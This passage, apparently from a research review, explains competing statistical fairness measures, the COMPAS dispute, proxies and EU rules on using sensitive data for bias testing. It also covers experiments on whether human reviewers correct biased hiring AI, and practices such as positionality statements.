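- Equal meaning of a score: people with the same score are equally likely to reoffend, whichever group they belong to. For every score s, P(reoffence | A, score s) = P(reoffence | B, score s).

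The four-fifths rule is a loose version of equal selection rates. The study of American hospital software found that scores lacked equal meaning, because Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score.

Researchers often check a score's meaning only at the cut-off, by asking whether the same share of flagged people reoffend in each group. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) calls this predictive parity.

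### Why the measures conflict

Let p be the share of a group who reoffend. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the software flags. Chouldechova shows that these three numbers fix the false positive rate (FPR), which is the share of people who don't reoffend but whom the software flags anyway:

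FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

The formula comes from counting people. In a group of 1,000, the software correctly flags 1,000 × p × TPR of them. Multiplying that number by (1 − PPV)/PPV gives the number of wrong flags. If PPV is 0.8, for example, there is one wrong flag for every four correct ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the 1,000 × (1 − p) people who don't reoffend gives the false positive rate.

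In this invented example, 80% of the people predicted to reoffend in each group do so (PPV), and 80% of the people who reoffend in each group were predicted to (TPR). But half of group A reoffends, compared with only a fifth of group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged correctly | 400 | 160 |
| Flagged wrongly | 100 | 40 |
| Share of flagged people who reoffend (PPV) | 80% | 80% |
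| False positive rate | 100 of 500, or 20% | 40 of 800, or 5% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 20% |

Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, but a person in group A who would never reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged. The court could lower group A's false positive rate to 5 per cent and keep PPV at 0.8, but the formula then requires a TPR of 0.2, so the software would flag a fifth of the reoffenders in group A and four-fifths of those in group B.

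In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a related result for scores that express probabilities. They considered three conditions: a given score corresponds to the same probability of reoffending in each group, reoffenders have the same average score in each group, and people who don't reoffend also have the same average score in each group. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have the same base rate (the share of people who reoffend). Even meeting all three approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The result also applies to a panel of human judges who give probabilities.

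When groups have equal base rates, the conditions can all be satisfied, but they won't necessarily be. Giving every defendant the same score would satisfy them, but the court would learn nothing about individuals. Perfect prediction would make error rates equal and give scores the same meaning in each group, but it could still leave selection rates unequal. In the invented example, perfect software would still flag 50 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B.

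### The COMPAS dispute

These proofs grew out of an argument about COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores American defendants. The news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS had rated Black defendants who did not reoffend as high risk nearly twice as often as comparable White defendants. Northpointe, its developer, replied that high-risk defendants of both races reoffended at similar rates.

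Both were right about their own measure. In Chouldechova's analysis of 6,150 defendants from ProPublica's data, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of White defendants reoffended within two years. With those base rates, a tool with the same positive predictive value and true positive rate for both races would have a false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual gap was wider because COMPAS also rated a larger share of Black reoffenders than White reoffenders as high risk.

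The base rates are open to dispute too. Kleinberg and colleagues describe such tools as predicting future arrest. If heavier policing of some districts accounts for part of the difference between 51 and 39 per cent, COMPAS could be equally accurate about arrests for both races and still overstate how often Black defendants commit crimes. Tests of error rates and of what a score means both treat the recorded outcome as the truth. A comparison of selection rates doesn't need the outcome, so it is useful when people distrust the records, but it also ignores any real difference between the groups.

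### Choosing a measure

The best choice depends partly on what happens to people after the software flags them. Suppose flagged defendants serve three years and the rest serve one. Chouldechova shows that, among people who don't reoffend, the gap between the two groups' average sentences equals the gap in their false positive rates multiplied by the extra time flagged defendants serve. In the invented example, this is 15 per cent of two years, so people in group A who don't reoffend would spend about three and a half months longer in prison on average.

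If a flag brings extra medical care, as in the hospital programme, a wrong flag costs the hospital money but does the patient little harm. Sick patients the software misses miss out on that care, so the share it overlooks in each group matters more.

People in different positions also have reason to prefer different measures. The recruiter who reads the agent's scores needs a score of 70 to mean the same for a man and a woman. A rejected woman who would have led the team well has reason to care how often the agent rejects good candidates, and it doesn't help her that the women who got interviews were as good as the men. Chouldechova considers equal selection rates well suited to employment, where the law may require them, but hard to justify for predicting crime.

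Dobbe and colleagues ask who gets to decide on the balance, a question that calculation cannot answer. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". European courts have some of the power to decide, but they do not simply apply a statistical measure of fairness. *Co-designing for Compliance* (He, Baranowska and colleagues, 2026) explains that a court examines whether a practice puts people at a particular disadvantage because of a protected characteristic such as ethnicity. The practice may still be lawful if it has a legitimate aim and is proportionate. A system's result on a fairness test therefore does not determine whether the system is legal.

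The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to look for bias in their data, but according to *It's complicated* (2025), a study of these provisions, the Act does not clearly define how. Unless a customer or regulator insists on a particular measure of bias, the developer will probably choose one. Developers who choose after seeing the results can pick whichever measure the system passes, so they should choose the measure and record their reasons before running the test.

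### Why removing race or gender is not enough

Some developers try to avoid the problem by withholding race and gender from the software. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) calls this "fairness through unawareness" and gives the example of leaving gender and ethnicity off CVs. Withholding those details prevents the software from using them explicitly, but other information can stand in for them.

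Such stand-ins are called proxies. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) lists postcodes, surnames and occupations as examples. It distinguishes simple proxies, which are single features, from complex ones, in which several features together reveal a person's group. According to *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), a browsing history can reveal gender this way even if no single page would.

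Removing every feature that correlates with gender would leave the recruiting agent with very little information, because work experience, hours and job titles may all differ between men and women. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* cites a narrower definition from the US Federal Reserve, under which a feature is a proxy only if it helps predict the outcome solely because of its link with a group. Experience of leading a team would not be a proxy, even if more men had it, because it plausibly helps people do the job. A career gap would be a proxy if it predicted managers' past decisions only because more women had one. Deciding whether a feature is a proxy again requires a view about what legitimately matters.

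Withholding gender can even make the scores less fair. Suppose a career gap slightly predicts poor performance among men but predicts nothing among women. An agent without gender data will learn a penalty somewhere between the two and apply it to everyone with a gap. Gender data would let it correct the mistake, but scoring men and women by different rules may itself be unlawful.

Testing for bias usually requires the information that developers removed. Van Bekkum (2024), in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, imagines an agency that pays smaller grants to students who live with their parents. Its software uses students' age, type of education and distance from their parents' home to look for those who falsely claim to have moved out. The software doesn't use ethnicity, but these factors could act as proxies for it. To find out, the agency must know the students' ethnicity and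 check whether the factors predict it, both separately and together, because a factor that doesn't predict ethnicity by itself may do so in combination with another.

Van Bekkum based the example on an audit of a real Dutch agency. The auditors did not have the sensitive data and tested for bias against groups that the law does not specifically protect. Such tests can give an early warning, but they can't establish how the software treats a particular ethnic group.

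### What EU law now allows

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, generally prohibits organisations from using "special categories" of especially sensitive personal data. Van Bekkum compares these categories with the six characteristics that EU anti-discrimination directives protect. Disability, religion, ethnic origin and sexual orientation are on both lists, but age and gender are not special categories under the GDPR. An employer can therefore test its recruiting agent for gender bias under the ordinary rules on personal data, but needs a special legal basis to test for ethnic bias.

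Consent is one possible basis, but a weak one in hiring. He and colleagues point out that applicants may feel unable to refuse a company deciding on their application. The AI Act originally added an exception in Article 10(5), but only for developers of high-risk systems while they were preparing and testing a system before release.

In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that exception with a wider one, Article 4a. It also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, along with developers and users of other AI systems and models. They may process sensitive data to detect and correct biases that are likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Processing must be "strictly necessary", and six conditions apply:

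- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job
- the organisation limits re-use of the data and protects them, for example by replacing names with codes
- only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents it
- no other party receives or sees the data
- the organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first
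- its records explain why the processing was strictly necessary

The European Commission proposed a looser test of "necessary" for the wider group, as *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains, but the adopted text kept "strictly necessary". European data protection authorities supported the aim of the proposals but warned against weakening the protection of personal data, according to a legal article on Mondaq. Their worry is reasonable, because a list of employees' religions is dangerous if it leaks or a future manager misuses it. *The AI Act's debiasing exception to the GDPR*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, adds that having the data does not guarantee that anyone can build a fair system.

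The wider exception permits testing for bias but does not require it. The permission already applies, and from 2 December 2027 developers of high-risk recruiting systems will have a duty to examine their data for bias. Under Article 4a, an employer that only uses such a system may test for bias but does not have to, so it can choose not to collect the data if it would rather not know.

Some of the conditions also fit poorly with systems that keep changing. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) observes that the law assumes an organisation will briefly bring in sensitive data, measure the bias and then remove the data. AI agents need repeated checks. If the company deleted its ethnicity data after correcting the recruiting agent and then retrained the agent, it would have to collect the data again to check whether the bias had returned.

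The ban on sharing the data appears to make it difficult for an employer that relies on Article 4a to give the data to an outside auditor. He and colleagues, whose study predates the change, designed a method that relies on consent and keeps the data from the employer. After receiving a decision, applicants can choose to tell an independent organisation their ethnicity. Software turns the answer into a number, say 3, and adds a random number, say 58. The employer stores 61, the independent organisation stores −58, and the software deletes the original. Neither party can work out the answer from its own number, but a secure calculation can combine the two and report only the totals for each group.

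The employer doesn't learn who answered either, because the software creates dummy numbers for people who declined. A European job platform with more than 10 million candidates helped design the method and built a demonstrator. If members of a minority are less willing to answer, though, the totals may be misleading. Small employers may also have too few answers to draw any conclusion.

### Deviation or standpoint?

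So far this section has treated bias as a departure from a standard that someone can measure and reduce, which is how Danks and London also define it. Waters and Honenberger give the example of a collection of photographs for training facial recognition in which more than half the faces are white, although white people make up between 10 and 25 per cent of the world's population. The developers can add other faces, or use the system only for the population that the photographs represent. They can then measure again to see whether the gap has closed.

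The main weakness of this approach is that the amount of bias it measures depends on the choice of baseline, which a precise figure can hide. The photographs are unbalanced relative to the world's population, but they might match the population of a particular country. Someone who wanted the system to make equally few mistakes for every group might reject both baselines and ask for extra photographs of whichever faces it got wrong most often.

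Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Bias to Positionality*, argue that bias is always relative to something, even when that something is left unstated. They cite a review by Ghosh and Wilson, which found that 82 per cent of 189 papers on AI bias gave no working definition of it. Waters and Honenberger could fairly reply that the fault lies with those papers, since Waters and Honenberger's definition requires a researcher to name the standard. But naming a standard does not justify it, and their category of "unfair treatment" still leaves open what counts as fair.

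Murray-Rust and colleagues think the problem is worse for language models in general use. When a model helps to write a story or explain a political dispute, there may be no decision to audit and no correct output to compare with. They propose asking whose perspective a model's output reflects. AI companies tend to present their models as neutral, and the writer Neuman suggests that models reflect a view from everywhere because they contain so many people's words. Murray-Rust and colleagues answer that particular people chose the documents, rated the answers and wrote the instructions, so the output reflects a particular perspective, even though its origin is no longer apparent.

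They distinguish between the standpoint of a model's creators, the behaviour the creators intend and the behaviour that results. The makers of C4, a large collection of web text, intended to filter out harmful material, but the filter also removed African American English and writing about LGBTQ people. A statement of the makers' intentions would not have revealed this.

The approach can also uncover questions that a bias test leaves out. A social network might find that its software wrongly rejects the names of some ethnic groups, and retrain it until the error rates are equal. Equal error rates would not settle what a "real name" is, who decides, or whether the network needs a real-name rule.

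If every model has a standpoint and none is neutral, there may be no ground for calling one discriminatory. The recruiting company could state publicly that its agent reflects the outlook of managers who value unbroken careers, and treat a rejected applicant's complaint as merely a different outlook. Murray-Rust and colleagues would not accept this, because they think stating a position should expose its owner to challenge. But a challenge can succeed only if there is a standard for judging it, and openness about a position does not provide one.

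They accept that the standard for systems that make decisions can come from outside, for example from Article 4a. They also note that the principle that nobody should suffer discrimination is itself a position, which people have not always held. It can still bind a company, because legislatures and courts have adopted it and can enforce it. The two approaches therefore conflict less than they appear to. Asking about standpoint is a good way to find out who chose a standard and whom they overlooked, and once there is a standard, measurement can show whether a system meets it.

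Some systems need both kinds of scrutiny. If the recruiting agent writes a note describing a career gap as "a concern", the wording reflects the standpoint of the managers and raters who shaped it, and no neutral description exists to compare it with. But the note also influences who gets an interview. If removing the gap from the application changes the agent's recommendation, the company has to justify the difference, and a court would not accept "this is our standpoint" as a sufficient answer.

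## Do human overseers correct a biased system?

A company that finds an unjustified bias in its recruiting agent can repair the agent or rely on a recruiter to notice and overrule its bad recommendations. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to make such oversight possible. Two hiring experiments tested whether people correct a biased AI in this way. Professionals largely ignored the AI in one experiment, while members of the public copied it closely in the other. In both, a biased AI made people's choices more biased in the same direction.

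### Professionals who mostly ignored the AI

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, describe an experiment by the European Commission's research centre. They first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. As a stand-in for work, each applicant had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as possible. Each also received a loan of 100 points, which grew to 300, and decided how much of the 300, if any, to repay.

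The researchers used the results to train AI models that predicted who would perform well. The discriminatory version used gender and nationality as well as age, education, income and an interview score. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The fair version had no information about gender or nationality.

Next, 1,411 professionals, half from human resources and half from banking, each chose between two applicants 12 times. A third of them decided alone, a third used the fair AI and a third used the discriminatory one. Participants earned more if the person they picked did more sums or repaid more of the loan. Before starting, they stated which kinds of applicant they preferred. The researchers explained each AI to its users and warned those with the discriminatory version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

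The AI graded every applicant. Even when two applicants' grades were two levels apart, the widest gap in the experiment, participants chose the one with the better grade only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. They followed the fair AI no more often than the discriminatory one, and rated both as equally fair despite the warning.

This looks like algorithm aversion, because following the advice would have led to better choices. The applicants the human resources professionals chose completed about 60 sums on average, no better than a random choice. Those the discriminatory AI recommended averaged 65, and those the fair version recommended averaged 61. These figures may overstate how well the models perform, because the models had learned from the same pool of applicants. Participants also received no feedback during the task, so they could not find out that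 the AI's recommendations were better than their own choices.

Participants relied little on the AI, but it still affected whom they chose. Those who decided alone somewhat favoured women and Germans. The team's conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, reports that the preference for women disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the discriminatory one. The discriminatory AI also made participants less likely to choose Italians. The longer report describes the gender result more cautiously, as a weaker preference for women overall and a clear bias against them only among male participants. Both report that the AI moved choices towards men and Germans.

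A small influence on each decision matters when it always favours the same group. Suppose 1,000 employers each choose between a man and a woman who are equally good, and an AI recommends the man every time. If 55 per cent of the employers agree with it, men get 550 jobs and women get 450, even though almost half the employers rejected the advice.

### Did they override the fair AI to suit themselves?

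Gaudeul and colleagues' data only partly support their conclusion that participants overrode the fair AI to choose the kinds of applicant they preferred. Participants who had said they preferred women were more likely to choose women, and those who had said they preferred Italians were more likely to choose Italians. But these preferences had no more influence on people who had an AI than on people who decided alone.

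That comparison tested a theory by the economist T. A. Khan, who suggested that accurate, unbiased advice could help a prejudiced employer discriminate more precisely. Suppose a woman's work is worth 7 and a man's is worth 6, and the employer will hire the woman only if her work is worth at least 2 more. With a perfect AI, the employer sees the true values and hires the man. Without it, the employer might misjudge them as 8 and 5 and hire the woman. If the AI had had this effect in the experiment, preferences would have mattered more with an AI than without one.

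Participants would probably have made much the same choices without the AI, although they did disagree with it when they preferred someone else. Agreement rates alone can be misleading. Suppose an employer choosing between a man and a woman picks the man 60 per cent of the time without advice, and an AI's advice adds five percentage points to the chances of whichever applicant it favours. The employer then agrees with the AI 65 per cent of the time when it favours the man, but only 45 per cent when it favours the woman. The advice has the same effect in both cases, even though these rates make the employer seem to follow it only when it matches their own preference.

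The results still give a good reason not to rely on a fair AI alone. German participants who used the fair AI were as biased against Italians as those who decided by themselves. In follow-up interviews, 13 volunteers tended to put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary of the study, recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. That seems sensible, since participants who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it.

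### Résumé screeners who copied the AI

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) found much stronger reliance among 528 people in the United States, recruited through an online platform. For each of four jobs, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Half saw high-status jobs such as nurse practitioner, and half saw low-status ones such as housekeeper.

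Two of the five candidates were White men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all four with similar qualifications. The fifth was plainly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any answer that included him. Every remaining answer therefore contained either two White men and one non-White man or the reverse, so the researchers could easily measure which group each participant favoured.

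Participants had no AI advice in the first round. In the other three, a simulated AI marked each candidate with a green tick or a red cross. Its advice was neutral in one round, moderately biased in another and severely biased in the third. For the moderate bias, the researchers used the rates at which three real language models had favoured White candidates, or reversed those rates. Under severe bias, the AI recommended only the two candidates of one race. The researchers told participants that the study's aim was to compare AI recommendations with human ones, and did not mention bias.

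They collected 2,300 answers. They dropped 345 because the participant had chosen the unqualified man, and another 429 because of an error in how often the AI recommended each group. The table shows the results for high-status jobs in the remaining 1,526.

| The AI's advice | How often the AI favoured White candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
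| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias towards non-White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards non-White candidates | 0% | 9% |

Under moderate bias, participants' overall rates did not differ significantly from the AI's, though this doesn't prove that they agreed with the AI about each candidate. Under severe bias, they resisted slightly but still followed the AI about 90 per cent of the time for high-status jobs and 85 per cent for low-status ones.

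The AI's bias explains the change in participants' choices much better than practice or tiredness does. The round without AI always came first, so practice or tiredness could have affected later choices. But the neutral round came at a random point among the biased ones, and participants showed no significant racial preference in it.

Participants who rated the AI's advice as poor after the task had still followed it to a surprising extent. When a severely biased AI favoured non-White candidates for high-status jobs, these participants were about 45 percentage points less likely to favour White candidates than without AI. People who called the advice unimportant shifted by only 4 points on average when severe bias matched common stereotypes about race and status, but by 49 points when it contradicted them. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the stereotypical bias was easier to spot. These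 comparisons were exploratory, so the exact figures matter less than the general pattern. A company can't find out whether its recruiter is immune to the agent's bias by asking whether the recruiter trusts the agent.

### Taking a bias test first

Half of the participants took an implicit association test before screening the résumés, and the rest took it afterwards. The test measures how quickly people sort words and pictures into categories. If people sort faster when "White" shares a key with words such as "competent" than when "Black" does, they are said to associate White people more strongly with high status. Employers often use such tests in unconscious bias training.

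According to the study's abstract, taking the test first can make people 13 per cent more likely to select candidates who don't fit the stereotype for a job. The statistical evidence is weaker than this suggests. The order of the tasks interacted significantly with the status of the job (p = 0.006), which means that taking the test first affected choices differently in high-status and low-status jobs, but none of the direct comparisons between groups showed a significant difference.

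Both results can be true. Suppose that taking the test first lowers the preference for White candidates by 7 percentage points in high-status jobs and raises it by 7 points in low-status jobs. Each change alone might be too small to distinguish from chance, but together they change the gap between the two kinds of job by 14 points, which is easier to detect. The 13 per cent figure is for one of the individual changes, the increase in the selection of Black candidates for high-status jobs, so it is only a trend.

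The significant interaction did not involve the AI's advice, and it covered the rounds with no AI or a neutral one as well as the biased rounds. The test may have made people choose less stereotypically in general, but this result doesn't show that it helped them resist a biased AI. People's scores on the test did not help predict their choices. The idea deserves a larger trial, but employers shouldn't expect a five-minute test to protect their applicants.

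### Why did one group follow the AI and the other ignore it?

The two experiments differed in many ways.

| | Commission experiment | Washington experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Human resources and banking professionals | Members of the public |
| Pay | Higher if the chosen applicant performed well | A flat $8.65 |
| Time | 12 choices within a session, most of which lasted 5 to 44 minutes | Four minutes for each set of five résumés |
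| Information about the AI | Whether it used gender and nationality | Nothing about bias |
| Form of the advice | A grade for each characteristic and an overall grade | A tick or a cross |
| Applicants | Different in education, income and interview score | Four with similar qualifications |

Neither team varied these features one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown. Professional experience and performance pay look like weaker explanations. In the Washington experiment, people who had hired or managed staff were influenced about as much as those who hadn't. Performance pay gave the Commission's participants a reason to think carefully, but it would also have rewarded them for following the AI.

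The warning about discrimination is not a convincing explanation either. If it had put people off the discriminatory AI, they should have followed the fair one more often, but they did not. Any mention of gender and nationality may have made both groups wary. Wilson and colleagues cite an experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), with German and Turkish candidates, in which people relied less on an AI's advice when they noticed its bias. Noticing bias in a particular recommendation may have more effect than reading a general warning beforehand.

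The researchers set a time limit to resemble real screening, and this pressure could have pushed the Washington participants towards the ticks. But *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, describes earlier findings on time pressure and automation bias as conflicting, and suggests that the effect depends on the task.

The most likely explanation is the kind of choice participants faced. When four candidates are about equally good, a tick is an easy way to decide between them, and following it seems to have no downside. The Commission's participants saw applicants who differed in several ways, and had just written down which differences mattered to them. They also saw a grade for each characteristic, so they could discount the grades they disagreed with. They seem to have done this to some extent with gender, because the AI's gender grades had only a marginal effect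 on their choices, but its nationality grades did make them favour Germans.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise says that the strength of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. A recruiter who has minutes to cut 400 applications to a shortlist is much like the Washington participants. A manager comparing two finalists after long interviews is more like the Commission's participants, and may largely ignore the AI.

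The review *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) describes "algorithm appreciation", a preference for a machine's judgement over a person's, particularly in analytical tasks where machines seem more objective. A recruiter could start with this preference and later develop algorithm aversion after seeing a few errors, without ever correcting the agent's bias.

### Following advice that fits a stereotype

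Selective adherence, in which an overseer accepts advice only when it confirms a prejudice, would be worse than either tendency because it would let through exactly the errors that need correcting. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) looked for it in experiments in the Netherlands. In one, people were more likely to follow advice that matched stereotypes about a group, whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human expert. The researchers didn't find this pattern when they repeated the test with civil servants, but they ran that test shortly after a national scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits, which may have made the civil servants more careful.

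Gaudeul and colleagues also cite Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), who found that officials dealing directly with the public trust AI recommendations that confirm their professional judgement. This trust is selective too, but it isn't necessarily prejudiced, because an experienced official who doubts a recommendation may have spotted a real mistake.

The two hiring experiments provide only limited support for selective adherence. In the Commission's experiment, the AI that favoured men influenced men more than women. The report gives contradictory results for nationality. In one passage, the AI's preference for Germans had a larger effect on Italian participants, but in another it had a larger effect on Germans. Participants' stated preferences, which are a more direct measure of what they wanted, did not change how much the AI influenced them.

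The Washington results count more clearly against selective adherence. In *AI’s threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* (2025), Wilson and Caliskan report that for high-status jobs, participants favoured White candidates 90.4 per cent of the time when a severely biased AI favoured them, and non-White candidates 90.7 per cent of the time when it favoured them instead. If people had followed only advice that fitted the stereotype, the second figure would have been much lower. Selective adherence may occur in some settings, but an employer can't assume that a recruiter who doesn't share the AI's prejudice will resist it.

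### Bias that outlasts the AI

People may also learn a bias from an AI and keep it. Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute (2023) tested this in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* by having participants classify images in an invented medical task. Some had help from an AI that made systematic errors. They made more of those errors than participants who worked alone, and kept making them after the researchers took the AI away.

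The task was new to the participants, so they may have treated the AI as a teacher. Experienced recruiters have more knowledge of their own to rely on and might learn less from the AI. Neither hiring experiment can settle this, because the Washington participants did the round without AI first and the Commission's participants never switched between arrangements.

If the effect occurs in hiring, switching off a biased agent would solve only part of the problem. A recruiter who has seen low scores next to career gaps for a year may have come to regard gaps as a sign of poor work. The company could test for this by asking the recruiter to assess pairs of unscored applications that are identical except for a career gap, before deploying the agent and again after removing it.

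### Recruiters who improved on the AI's list

The most encouraging evidence comes from real recruiters in Denmark. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, the country's largest job portal, where Kaya works. For each vacancy, software recommended 100 people from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Recruiters could review these recommendations and then search for others, or skip them and search on their own. The database hid candidates' names, photographs and gender.

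Kaya and Bogers divided the rate at which women were selected by the rate for men, so a ratio of 1 means parity. In vacancies where recruiters looked at the software's recommendations, the ratio was 0.71 for its top choices, 0.79 for the people recruiters contacted from the same list, and 0.88 for those they then found by searching. The last two groups combined had a ratio of 0.85. In vacancies where recruiters skipped the recommendations, the ratio was 0.81.

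The recruiters therefore reduced the software's imbalance without removing it. They could not see anyone's gender, though a CV may contain clues, so they could not have done this simply by counting women. Kaya and Bogers think closer attention helped. In vacancies where recruiters used the recommendations, the ratio rose from 0.73 for the CVs they saw in a list to 0.78 for those they opened and 0.85 for the people they contacted.

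The comparison between 0.71 and 0.79 is more reliable than the one between 0.85 and 0.81 because it concerns the same vacancies. In the second comparison, the two sets of jobs may have differed from the start, because recruiters chose when to use the recommendations, partly based on how difficult a vacancy seemed and its industry.

The ratios also cover everyone whose CV was available, whether or not they were qualified for the job, so part of the gap may reflect differences in who does which work. Far more men than women in Denmark are electricians, for example. There was no sign that a better balance made the lists less suitable. Candidates were slightly more likely to respond positively to vacancies with a higher ratio, although the link was very weak.

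### When the score is arbitrary

Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, ran a randomised experiment during a selective US university's real admissions process. They built two models that were about equally accurate at predicting admission. Both models scored each of 19,545 applications from 1 to 10, but they disagreed about 14,305 applicants. The researchers chose at random which score the admissions officers would see.

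If the officers had been relying heavily on the score, applicants who happened to get the higher one would have been admitted noticeably more often. Their admission rate was only 0.42 percentage points higher, which could easily be due to chance. This is less conclusive than it sounds because the university admitted only about 4 per cent of applicants with the lower score. An increase of 0.42 points is therefore an improvement of about a tenth, and the data are compatible with anything from a slight disadvantage to an improvement of about a quarter.

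The experiment tested arbitrary differences between scores, not bias against a group, so it shows that experienced staff can keep an unreliable score from dominating their decisions. It doesn't show whether they would recognise a discriminatory one. Lee and colleagues can't tell whether the officers mostly ignored the score or took it seriously but discounted small differences. The officers had essays and recommendation letters to read, and the university told them to treat the score as a rough signal and never as a cut-off.

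Lee and colleagues describe two studies of child-welfare hotlines in which staff did correct an algorithm. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, Cheng and colleagues found a 9 per cent gap between the rates at which call screeners referred Black and white children for investigation. The gap would have been 20 per cent if the screeners had followed the algorithm alone. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that hotline staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

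A smaller racial gap doesn't prove that the staff made better decisions about individual children. The second study is stronger on that point, because it shows that people distinguished wrong scores from right ones. Discretion can also widen the gap, as it did when judges in Kentucky overrode bail recommendations more harshly for Black defendants.

Recruiters in Denmark could search the whole database, university admissions officers read the essays, and hotline staff knew things about a call that the score left out. They all had information besides the AI's verdict. People who only monitor a system may do worse. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene when a recommendation was among the least accurate. This favours having the recruiting company's recruiter read a sample of applications and form a view before seeing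 the agent's scores. The recruiter could then compare the two and ask why they differ.

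## Can reflexive practice reduce inherited bias?

A recruiter who assesses an application before seeing the agent's score, and then asks why the score differs from their own view, has begun to examine an assumption. Reflexive practice would make this a habit for recruiters and for the people who build the agent. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this, but the studies behind four of them mostly describe what people noticed about their own work, and none measured whether an AI system treated groups more fairly afterwards. An experiment on about 400 engineers did measure bias, but it tested simple reminders and written advice, which require much less of a developer than reflexive practice does.

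### Positionality statements

A positionality statement is a short passage in which researchers describe their background and how it may have influenced their work. They consider facts such as nationality, training and employer, work out which decisions each could have affected, and report both. A developer of the recruiting agent might write that nobody on the team had ever taken a long break from work, and that the team therefore never asked whether it was fair to score career gaps. Linking the team's background to a specific decision makes the statement more useful than disclosure alone, because readers then know where to look for a problem.

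Many published positionality statements disclose identity without examining its influence on the research. In *Disclosure without Engagement*, Schroeder, Pareek and Barocas (2025) analysed every positionality statement published from 2018 to 2024 at FAccT, a conference on the fairness and accountability of computer systems. Statements became much more common in 2024, after the organisers recommended them. They found some thoughtful examples, but also authors who listed aspects of their identity without discussing what difference these made, and authors who cited their identity to excuse what were really choices of method. They also found a notable lack of reflection on what working for industry might mean. This is a serious omission, because a salary from a company that sells hiring software could easily influence a study of hiring software.

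A bare list of identities can even do harm. Schroeder and colleagues worry that readers will use stereotypes to guess what someone from a particular group thinks, even though the practice is meant to counter bias.

Researchers in human-computer interaction report similar problems with positionality statements. *Exploring Positionality in HCI* (2025), which includes the views of 75 researchers, found that many see the statements as a box-ticking exercise, and that authors seldom discuss how their position influenced the research. FAccT (2026) still provides for the statements in its August instructions, but authors must omit them from their first submission because they could reveal the authors' identities to reviewers. As a result, reviewers cannot use the statements to question the authors' choices.

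These studies examined what people write and think about the statements. They did not test whether writing a statement changes the research or a system built from it. Schroeder and colleagues recommend that researchers start testing whether such measures work.

### Mapping how biases connect

The Bias Network Approach relies more on conversation than on writing. Arriagada-Bruneau, López and Davidoff (2025), in *A Bias Network Approach (BNA) to Encourage Ethical Reflection Among AI Developers*, object to treating each bias as a separate fault at one stage of development. A bias that enters with the data can reappear later, after the developers think they have dealt with it. Their method therefore traces the links between biases, and "prompters" from outside the team help by questioning the developers. At least one prompter should have technical training in AI, and the others should know ethics,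 philosophy or social science.

The work has three stages:

1. The developers describe their experience, the project's aims and the data. The prompters study the project and prepare open questions.
2. In a joint interview, the two groups go through the project from the choice of problem to the use of the results. They draw a map that links decisions and shortages to biases, and biases to their effects on the model and on the people it serves.
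3. The groups meet again to discuss the map. The developers decide what to change and record their reasons.

The three researchers tried this with a team in Chile that had built a language model for public hospitals. In 2017, more than 1.5 million people in Chile were waiting for a referral, with an average wait of over 400 days. The model picks out diseases, body parts, medicines and other details from doctors' and dentists' referral notes, so that health officials can see, for example, which diseases have the most patients waiting. A researcher in applied mathematics, a computer engineer and a dentist from the team took part, and two of them came back for the second session. The process took about three hours for the developers and eight for each prompter.

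The conversation brought up choices that the team had barely noticed making. The developers had asked 29 health services for data, and 23 supplied it. They then kept only diagnoses longer than 100 characters, and dental notes tend to be shorter. They labelled 5,000 of the remaining referrals by hand to train and test the model. Dental referrals made up 41 per cent of these but only 12 per cent of the full collection, partly because the team wanted to use its dentist's expertise. "We did not make any conscious decisions about it," one developer said.

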